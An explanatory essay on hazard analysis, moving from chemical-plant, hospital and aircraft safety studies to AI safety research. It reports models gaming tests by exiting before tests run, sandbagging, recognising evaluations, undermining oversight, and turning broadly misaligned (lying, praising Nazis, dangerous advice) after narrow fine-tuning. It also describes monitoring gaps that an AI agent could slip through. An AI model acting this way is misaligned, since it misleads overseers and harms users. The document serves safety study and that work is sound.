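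Experimenters can also test the most important assumptions before they run the full experiment. Nobody could safely test whether the atmosphere would burn, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted better measurements of how nitrogen nuclei react, which a laboratory can make while heating only a tiny amount of material. Kent thought a cautious programme of smaller experiments could have tightened the limits for RHIC.

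## How well does hazard analysis work in practice?

Nobody can directly measure the chance that a particular safety argument is flawed, but researchers can ask several teams to analyse the same plant and see whether they agree. If they don't, at least one team must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

The European Commission paid for a test like this between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed a plant that stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator, and two public research centres compared their results. All the teams had the same documents and could visit the site.

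Every team identified the most important accidents, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn that methods that agree on the main accidents can still differ greatly in how well they find causes and preventive measures.

Six of the teams then estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. Their first estimates differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. The organisers had them recalculate using the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, which helped a lot in some cases but not in others:

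| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After sharing assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 7,000 | 44 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,000 |

Much of the early disagreement was about simple facts. For example, one team counted 10 metres of a feed pipe and another counted 1,000. After the recalculation, estimates for seven of the 11 accidents were within a factor of 100 of each other.

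The truck's unloading arm remained an exception because one team had split the accident into four causes, including the truck moving unintentionally. The team had failure data for only one cause and guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Its estimate was far higher than the others, but it may not have been the worst, since guessing at a likely cause may be better than leaving it out.

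The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. One team estimated that if one of the pressurised tanks burst, the ammonia could still kill about 1% of people 570 metres away. Another put that distance at 3,800 metres. A town planner who relied on the higher figure would have to keep houses out of an area about 44 times as large. Some teams meant different things by the "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape into the air at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold.

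The rankings were more consistent. All six teams that estimated probabilities put a burst truck tank among the least likely accidents, and four put the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, and came close to the opposite ranking, with the truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least. Its method ignores how good each safeguard is. But the agreement among the other six is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them took failure rates from the same sources and could share an error.

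Large disagreements between teams don't always change the decision. With an invented, crowded population around the plant, the teams' estimates of the deaths in an accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit at that frequency would be 10, so every team that made the calculation found the risk too high. If the plant had been closer to the limit, the decision could have depended on which team the authorities hired. The authorities might not have noticed this, since in an earlier European exercise individual teams gave margins of error much narrower than the spread between teams.

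### Two hospital teams

Hospitals also use FMEA to look for ways that treatment could go wrong. In 2009 the pharmacy researchers Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber had two teams separately analyse how staff give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams worked at different hospitals in the same English health trust. They divided the process into similar steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

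The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50, or 34%. If it found 34% of all failures, the total is 50/0.34, or about 147. Together the teams listed 83, so they would have missed about 64. This calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Both teams probably found the obvious ones, which would make the true total higher. But they may have described some of the same failures in different words, which would make it lower.

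In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared the two teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams had listed the types of 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%. Seven of the other nine incidents were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. STPA might have helped here, because it covers failures to take a needed action.

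Shebl and colleagues also criticise how FMEA teams commonly decide what to fix first. A team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. But the scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. A failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets a product of 192, the same as a much more severe one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to the severity of each raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

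The teams' scores had little connection with the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, but the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or staff may not have reported every incident.

### Does the choice of method matter?

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the people who report that STPA does better than older methods have often helped to develop it. Their own comparison used a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed the system with STPA, and another then did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the first results.

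Sulaman and colleagues found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA. They report that FMEA missed nine of the STPA hazards, but their table shows that it missed 11. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. If each of those FMEA pairs is counted as one hazard, the combined list has 30 hazards, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19.

STPA and FMEA found much the same types of hazard, including software errors, which some supporters of STPA say the older methods can't find. But only STPA identified the danger that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason, and only FMEA identified a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the highest risk score in that analysis. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as signals that arrive late.

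This is one case study with one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The two analysts shared a larger part of their combined list (11 of 30) than the hospital teams did (17 of 83), even though the hospital teams used the same method. The subjects are too different for a precise comparison, but it seems quite possible that the choice of analyst matters as much as the method. In a fairer test, several teams would use each method. Until then, Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do looks wrong, and doing two separate analyses looks like a good idea, whatever the methods.

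### The Nimrod safety case

People sometimes do hazard analysis mainly to produce a document rather than to find hazards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's Ministry of Defence had one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer who led the official inquiry said in a speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), that the fire started when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe. This is much the same hazard as open ether next to a hot plate.

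The defence company BAE Systems and a ministry team had written the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In his 2009 report, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it missed the key dangers.

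Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a "tick-box" exercise, according to a passage of his report quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. But over those years the aircraft had aged, their maintenance problems had grown and they had begun flying more missions. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone either, according to Haddon-Cave's speech *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary.

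Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He is probably right, even allowing for hindsight, because fuel near a hot surface is a basic hazard and the history of leaks was available.

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without good reason. It identifies examples in past accidents and in everyday safety work. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

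A favourable analysis is evidence of safety only if dangerous designs are less likely than safe ones to receive one. Suppose 10% of designs are dangerous and analysts approve 99% of the safe ones. If they also approve 95% of the dangerous ones, an approved design still has a 9.6% chance of being dangerous. If they approve only 30% of the dangerous ones, the chance falls to 3.3%. The documents might look equally thorough in both cases. A more informative measure would be how often an analysis has led the company to change a design or cancel a plan.

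### Why bother, then?

Writing an analysis down lets other people check it. In the ammonia project, the organisers could trace a 20,000-fold disagreement to details such as pipe lengths because the teams had recorded their assumptions. Lauridsen and colleagues want every risk assessment to state its assumptions clearly so that the authorities can check them, though they admit that listing them all is difficult. If an expert only says that a plant is safe, there is much less to check. But somebody still has to read the analysis critically. The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger even though it had an independent adviser.

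Finding half the hazards is better than finding none, as long as it doesn't make people careless. If an analysis halves the chance of an accident per run, but people feel safe enough to do three times as many runs, the laboratory should expect 1.5 times as many accidents. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* similarly criticises the Nimrod safety case for giving people a false sense of security and taking resources away from managing safety. It cites the judge Lord Cullen, who wrote after a rail accident that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk and were not "an end in themselves".

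People can also use incidents to correct an analysis. The hospital teams could add omitted doses to their lists after seeing the reports. This works well for frequent, minor failures. Experimenters with no incident records of their own can still use reports of near misses in similar work.

None of these studies measured whether hazard analysis prevents accidents. A trial would have to be very large because serious accidents are rare. For example, a plant without hazard analysis might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and analysis might halve it. Researchers would then need about 45,000 plant-years in each group (4,500 plants for ten years) to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Regulators also require analysis at many dangerous plants, so a comparison group would be hard to find.

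Accident investigations are weak evidence about how well hazard analysis works. The Chemical Safety Board linked most of the reactive chemical accidents it could explain to poor hazard analysis, but it had no figure for how common poor analysis was at plants without accidents. If it was just as common there, the finding wouldn't suggest that better analysis prevents accidents.

A more practical trial would give many teams designs in which researchers had planted hazards. It could measure what share of the hazards each team found, how many false alarms each team raised, and whether the method or the team made more difference. But the trial couldn't show whether companies would act on the results.

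## Does leaving dangerous material out of training make an AI model safe?

A trial big enough to show whether hazard analysis prevents accidents would need thousands of chemical plants. AI researchers can test avoidance more easily, by training otherwise identical models with and without the material thought to be dangerous. Such tests suggest that leaving material out works better for keeping specialised knowledge from a model than for preventing bad behaviour, which a model can pick up from material that has little to do with it.

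### Removing knowledge

Some developers release models that anyone can download and alter. They can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training with a little fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They focused on biology that might help somebody make a weapon, and tested the models' knowledge of it with questions on related but less sensitive material.

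Their filter had two steps. A program searched each document for listed terms and let through those with few or none, which were more than 90% of the total. A small AI model then scored the rest, and the filter discarded those that scored too high. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the scoring and discarded every document the program had flagged. This removed about 8% of the documents for pretraining, which is the first and longest stage of training.

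O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that kept models from comparing the possible answers. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove, while safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps. Because a model can't reveal information it never learned, Kletz's argument about chemical stocks seems to apply here.

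But somebody can supply the knowledge later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they used it successfully. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. No defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore recover some of what the filter removed, although a person with the same search engine could find it too.

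*DETER* (2026) reports much weaker resistance for medical knowledge. A filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research text to match an unfiltered model's prediction error. The results don't directly conflict, because a model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer specialist questions. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't very much. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text, since the research dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

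*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise filter, which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents and becomes more effective as models grow. But the filter identifies text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that gives a model a dangerous ability. The chemical lists had a similar weakness, because they named substances but the danger often came from reactions.

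### The same code, a different request

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, meaning they departed harmfully from how a model should behave. The rate rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment.

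Betley and colleagues also made two comparison sets:

| Training set | What the user asked for | Code in the answer | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a programming task | Insecure | Often misaligned |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Not broadly misaligned |
| Secure | Help with a programming task | Secure | Not broadly misaligned |

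The insecure and educational sets contain identical answers, so the code alone can't explain why only the insecure set caused broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it changes what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. Somebody who hides flaws in a customer's program may well be malicious, but writing the same code for a security class is just helping.

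A filter that searched for insecure code would discard both sets. It would also keep reckless medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment too.

The educational set isn't completely harmless, though. Dubiński and colleagues used it to train seven copies of GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and collected 100 answers from each copy to each of eight questions. Almost none of the answers were misaligned when they asked the questions normally, but 7.1% were when they worded the questions like a teacher's request. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the insecure code had some effect even with an innocent explanation. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

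### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose its eight main questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6%, compared with 20% on the main eight. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 openly available models twice on 5,400 code examples. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

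They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave more widely. In five of the seven training runs that produced the wider misbehavior, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. The training material was the same either way, so the amount of training matters as well as the content.

Other features of the data and the test matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to fix the problem almost at once largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. The effect is real, but 20% is a poor guide to how often it would appear in another model.

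### What a leaky filter leaves behind

If half of 10,000 training examples are bad and a filter removes 90% of the bad ones, 500 bad examples remain out of 5,500, or about 9%. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on similar mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. With 10% insecure code, a model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when instructed to format its answers like code.

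When 20% of the examples were insecure code, the same instruction produced misaligned answers 22% of the time in GPT-4o and 31% in GPT-4.1. Both models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure. A developer who checked only those questions would wrongly conclude that the filter had worked.

The cue that brings out the misbehaviour can be hard to guess. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes with a poisonous ingredient, all for fish dishes. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. More thorough filtering would still help, because the rates of misaligned answers generally rose with the share of bad examples.

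### Learning to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule, for example by writing a program that exits before the tests run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat like this on programming tasks. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and try to undermine oversight.

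The Anthropic team then changed the instructions during training to present cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has begun using this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train its Claude models. Training the models afterwards to behave well in conversation was less effective. It removed the misbehaviour from conversation-like tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks.

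Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. With inoculation prompting, they still cheated, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also mention another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit, so the technique may not work for every model.

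Avoidance worked in this experiment too. When Jose and Stastny fixed the flaws that allowed cheating, the models didn't become broadly misaligned. Fixing the flaws is probably the better solution if developers can find them all, but a model might discover ways to cheat before they do. Inoculation prompting is a safeguard for the flaws they miss, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction used in training, or even one that resembled it, could later bring out misbehaviour.

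### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Pretraining text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this text makes models behave worse. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of imaginary situations, each with one acceptable and one misaligned choice. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned one:

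| Change to the training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Remove most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Add documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Add documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, and much of the benefit survived further training. But the comparison somewhat favoured adding examples, because the added documents showed an AI making the right choice in situations very similar to those in the test, while the filter discarded most discussion of AI, including neutral and favourable text. A more selective filter might do better. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so small differences could be due to chance.

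None of this protected the models from emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

Training on good examples can also influence a model less than it seems to. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about fictional shipping dispatchers who put a charter of rules before profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where the rules and profit favoured the same choice. When the two conflicted in new cases, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

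Jose and Stastny tried to replace inoculation prompting by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as useful and acceptable. As they intended, its answers then described cheating favourably. But after the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents.

### Why does misbehaviour spread?

The best-supported explanation is that a model generalises from what its behaviour implies in context. When researchers kept the insecure code or the cheating in training but changed how the request or instructions presented it, the wider misbehaviour fell sharply in both cases. These results don't show what happens inside the model.

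One theory is that fine-tuning brings out a badly behaved character, or persona, that the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, identified internal features that correspond to such personas and found that they control the effect. A rival theory, in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that developers trained into the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at first deteriorated more. This fits the second theory, but they acknowledge that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

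Cases of emergent misalignment probably do not all share one internal pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a pattern found in a copy trained on insecure code. This raised the misalignment rate, while removing the medical model's own pattern lowered it.

It is also unclear how much pretraining matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, which suggests that the starting point has some influence. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in a small artificial setting, that changing the pretraining mix had little effect on how far misbehaviour spread from an easy task.

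### When is exclusion worth it?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered text. The distinction seems useful but is probably too sharp, since removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

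Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is a good layer of protection, as long as developers also control what people can supply to the model later. To prevent bad behaviour the same way, developers need some account of how the model will generalise before they can tell what to remove. Without one, they might discard the educational code and keep the bad medical advice.

Developers could test a proposed exclusion by training small models with and without the material. However, the problem might not appear in a small model, just as T2's one-litre reactor never showed that the full-scale process needed cooling. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned. A useful test would therefore need a model close in size to the real one, with both ordinary questions and questions that resemble the training material.

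## How is hazard analysis applied to building frontier AI?

Training a test model close in size to the real one is expensive, so developers of frontier AI mostly test the real model, during training and again before release. Their policies specify which safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. These policies work more like a list of dangerous chemicals than like a HAZOP. Some researchers have started to apply safety engineering methods to AI developers. By September 2026, OpenAI was writing safety cases before some of its training runs.

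### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

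OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes similar policies at three developers in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards aren't good enough.

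Developers have to think about how a model could cause harm to decide what to test and where to set the threshold. After that, staff mostly compare scores with the threshold. For example, a rule might require any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test to run in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. This rule is enough if the test measures hacking ability properly and the sandbox contains the model. A hazard analyst would also want to know what the sandbox connects to, who can change its settings and whether anyone reads its alarms.

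Like the chemical lists, thresholds are fairly clear, and a developer can use them as stop rules by setting them in advance. But they can similarly miss a danger that doesn't fit the tests. In 2025 OpenAI kept several worrying abilities out of its tracked categories because they didn't yet meet its criteria. One was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also mentions failures during internal use that earlier evaluations hadn't captured.

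In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI has since proposed a more general threshold. Developers would pass each of a series of capability levels only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. A general measure like this could trigger caution about dangers that nobody has listed, but it doesn't show how they would arise, so developers would still have to work out which safeguards are sufficient.

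### Legal duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers to evaluate and mitigate what it calls systemic risks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) summarize both in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, and write that the California law also requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk.

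The European code describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Carlucci and colleagues think neither set of rules defines the term completely enough for consistent oversight. They add that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard, so developers have a lot of freedom in how they look for the risks.

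OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the two sets of rules. According to OpenAI (2026), it applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, an article on a minor news site, gives the new framework's threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. The new framework's processes cover released models, but they cover internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Much of the danger may come before release, while only the developer's staff are using a model.

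### Tracing causes inside a developer

Two recent studies start from Leveson's STAMP model. STAMP treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, so under it almost any accident involves some loss of control, with or without AI. Barrett and colleagues use the model to bring together different fears about AI, from a sudden escape to a gradual loss of human influence. They go through the parts of a simple control loop: the controller's rules, its beliefs about the process, the process itself, the sensors, the actuators that carry out commands, and the delays between them. For each part, they provide prompts about how AI could make it go wrong.

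They test the prompts on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They don't fully address systems that have several AI agents, systems that have no single controller, or systems in which an AI changes its own training. The framework also assumes that the AI system will exist, so it can't help anyone decide whether to train it.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a whole organisation instead. They imagined a typical frontier developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. An agent like this might be able to change the developer's own software, and perhaps the systems that train and test it. The danger they examined is that people could no longer limit, check, reverse or stop its changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed the developer from public documents and assumed that it already had sandboxes, monitoring and human review of code. They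 then applied STPA and two related methods:

| Method | What the analyst looks for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Gaps in the published plan for running the system | About 50 gaps and inconsistencies |
| STPA | Commands that would be unsafe in some context | Among others, an order to stop the agent that comes too late |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Ways that ordinary variation could wear down safety when nothing has failed | Four patterns of decay |

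The public documents were fairly detailed about technical controls, but even there the analysts questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

The documents were much vaguer about who is in charge. They didn't name anyone with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute the AI's work. Nor did they name anyone to maintain the access rules, report incidents, or assess catastrophic risks and write the quarterly summaries. They did name someone who could widen deployment by allowing temporary use before an audit.

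Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have filled these roles without telling the public. But the law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to check them. The missing authority to pause would matter most in an emergency, when the agent might keep running while staff worked out who could stop it.

In the STPA, the order to stop can come too late even if no part fails. The oversight team might recognise the danger but have to follow a slow approval procedure, or the warning might wait in a queue. The operator of the invented vessel faces a very similar delay, having to telephone the shift manager before starting the quench.

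FRAM identifies another kind of common-cause problem, one that develops slowly. One group in the imagined company sets the policies for the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitors. If that group comes under pressure to work faster, it may relax all these policies together. Suppose four independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes. All four miss the same change 1 time in 10,000. If every check gradually gets worse until it misses 30%, that rises to 81 times in 10,000, although no single check looks broken.

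The other three patterns are more specific to AI. A new model can arrive overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old one. People can gradually come to judge the agent's new code by the code it wrote earlier. And a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may simply confirm the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents, so they don't know whether any of this happens at a real developer. They also discarded two of their initial patterns, one of which was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed.

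### Why not a fault tree?

Carlucci and colleagues set aside the older methods. They objected that fault trees trace an accident to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They thought that HAZOP needs process steps with a well-defined purpose and doesn't suit a system that might work against its controllers, and that FMEA could miss dangers that come from how parts interact.

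They rejected numerical models because people would have to break a loss of control into steps and estimate the probability of each. Nobody has an established way to break it into steps, and there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate the probabilities. Tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are too immature to make up for the missing data. For cyberattacks, by contrast, analysts have a standard breakdown of the steps and decades of data.

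The argument against an overall number seems right, but the argument against the older methods is weaker. A fault tree can include a correct command given at the wrong time, as the drawbridge example in the NASA guide shows. A HAZOP team could also ask what follows from "less monitoring" or "more access", because those parts of a developer's system do have a clear purpose. When STPA and FMEA were compared on a car's braking system, each caught hazards that the other missed. An analyst with time for only one method might well choose STPA for a frontier developer, but that isn't a good reason to exclude the others.

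### Approving the next stage of training

An STPA of a single decision shows what this adds to a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model in stages, and a panel of senior staff must approve each one. Employees already use the version from the last stage to write code, and it has a known fault: it sometimes deletes a security check to make a program run. The next stage includes training to correct this. Two hazards are enough for the example:

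- H1: The model is more capable than its safeguards can handle.
- H2: People rely on a model with a known dangerous fault.

The action to analyse is "approve the next training stage":

| Type of unsafe action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The panel withholds approval, and employees go on using the faulty version | H2 |
| Provided when harmful | The panel approves the stage although the model can already get out of its sandbox | H1 |
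| Too early, too late or out of order | The panel approves the stage before engineers have adapted the monitors to the new model | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval stays in force after the model has outgrown the safeguards that the panel reviewed | H1 |

Withholding approval is dangerous here only because people are still using the model. A stored copy that nobody runs does nothing, so a developer can usually reach a safe state much more easily than the operators of a nuclear reactor can. The panel therefore needs a rule that it must decide whether to withdraw or restrict the current version whenever it withholds approval. Someone must also have the authority to carry out that decision, and Carlucci and colleagues found no such person in the public record.

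The panel should decide when each approval expires, because otherwise the permission lasts until somebody ends it. Suppose the developer has tested its safeguards on models that score up to 60 on the hacking test. The current model scores 50, and its score has been rising by 4 points for every 1,000 training steps. At that rate, it would reach 60 after 2,500 steps. If the panel uses the half-distance rule from the critical experiments, the approval expires after 1,250 steps and somebody tests the model again. The panel would be wise to allow fewer steps, because hacking scores could jump, and nobody has a theory of them as good as the one physicists have of how neutrons multiply.

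The analyst then looks for reasons why a sensible panel might approve a dangerous stage:

- The model recognised the test and behaved better than it would in normal use.
- The test results came from an earlier version of the model.
- The monitoring team had found a problem, but its report hadn't reached the panel.
- The panel read only a summary by the training team, which wanted to continue.

Changing the threshold wouldn't help much with any of these. Each needs its own safeguard, such as a rule that the panel hears directly from the monitoring team.

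### Safety cases before training

A safety case is one way to present such findings to the people who make the decision. British nuclear regulators and companies have used these structured arguments since 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have since drafted examples, including an argument that a model isn't capable of serious cyberattacks. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 also called for an "affirmative case" about models with misaligned goals, in which the company would have to identify the main risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

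In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that earlier frameworks had focused largely on the release of finished models, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. The company had started preparing safety cases before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines, which call for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

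The technical guidelines cover training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some details. Developers should remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models notice they are in a test. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders, so training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Records of what AI agents do should be tamper-proof, so investigators can rely on them.

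The rules for managers are closer to the hold points of a critical experiment. They appear in a Chinese account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- Somebody from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
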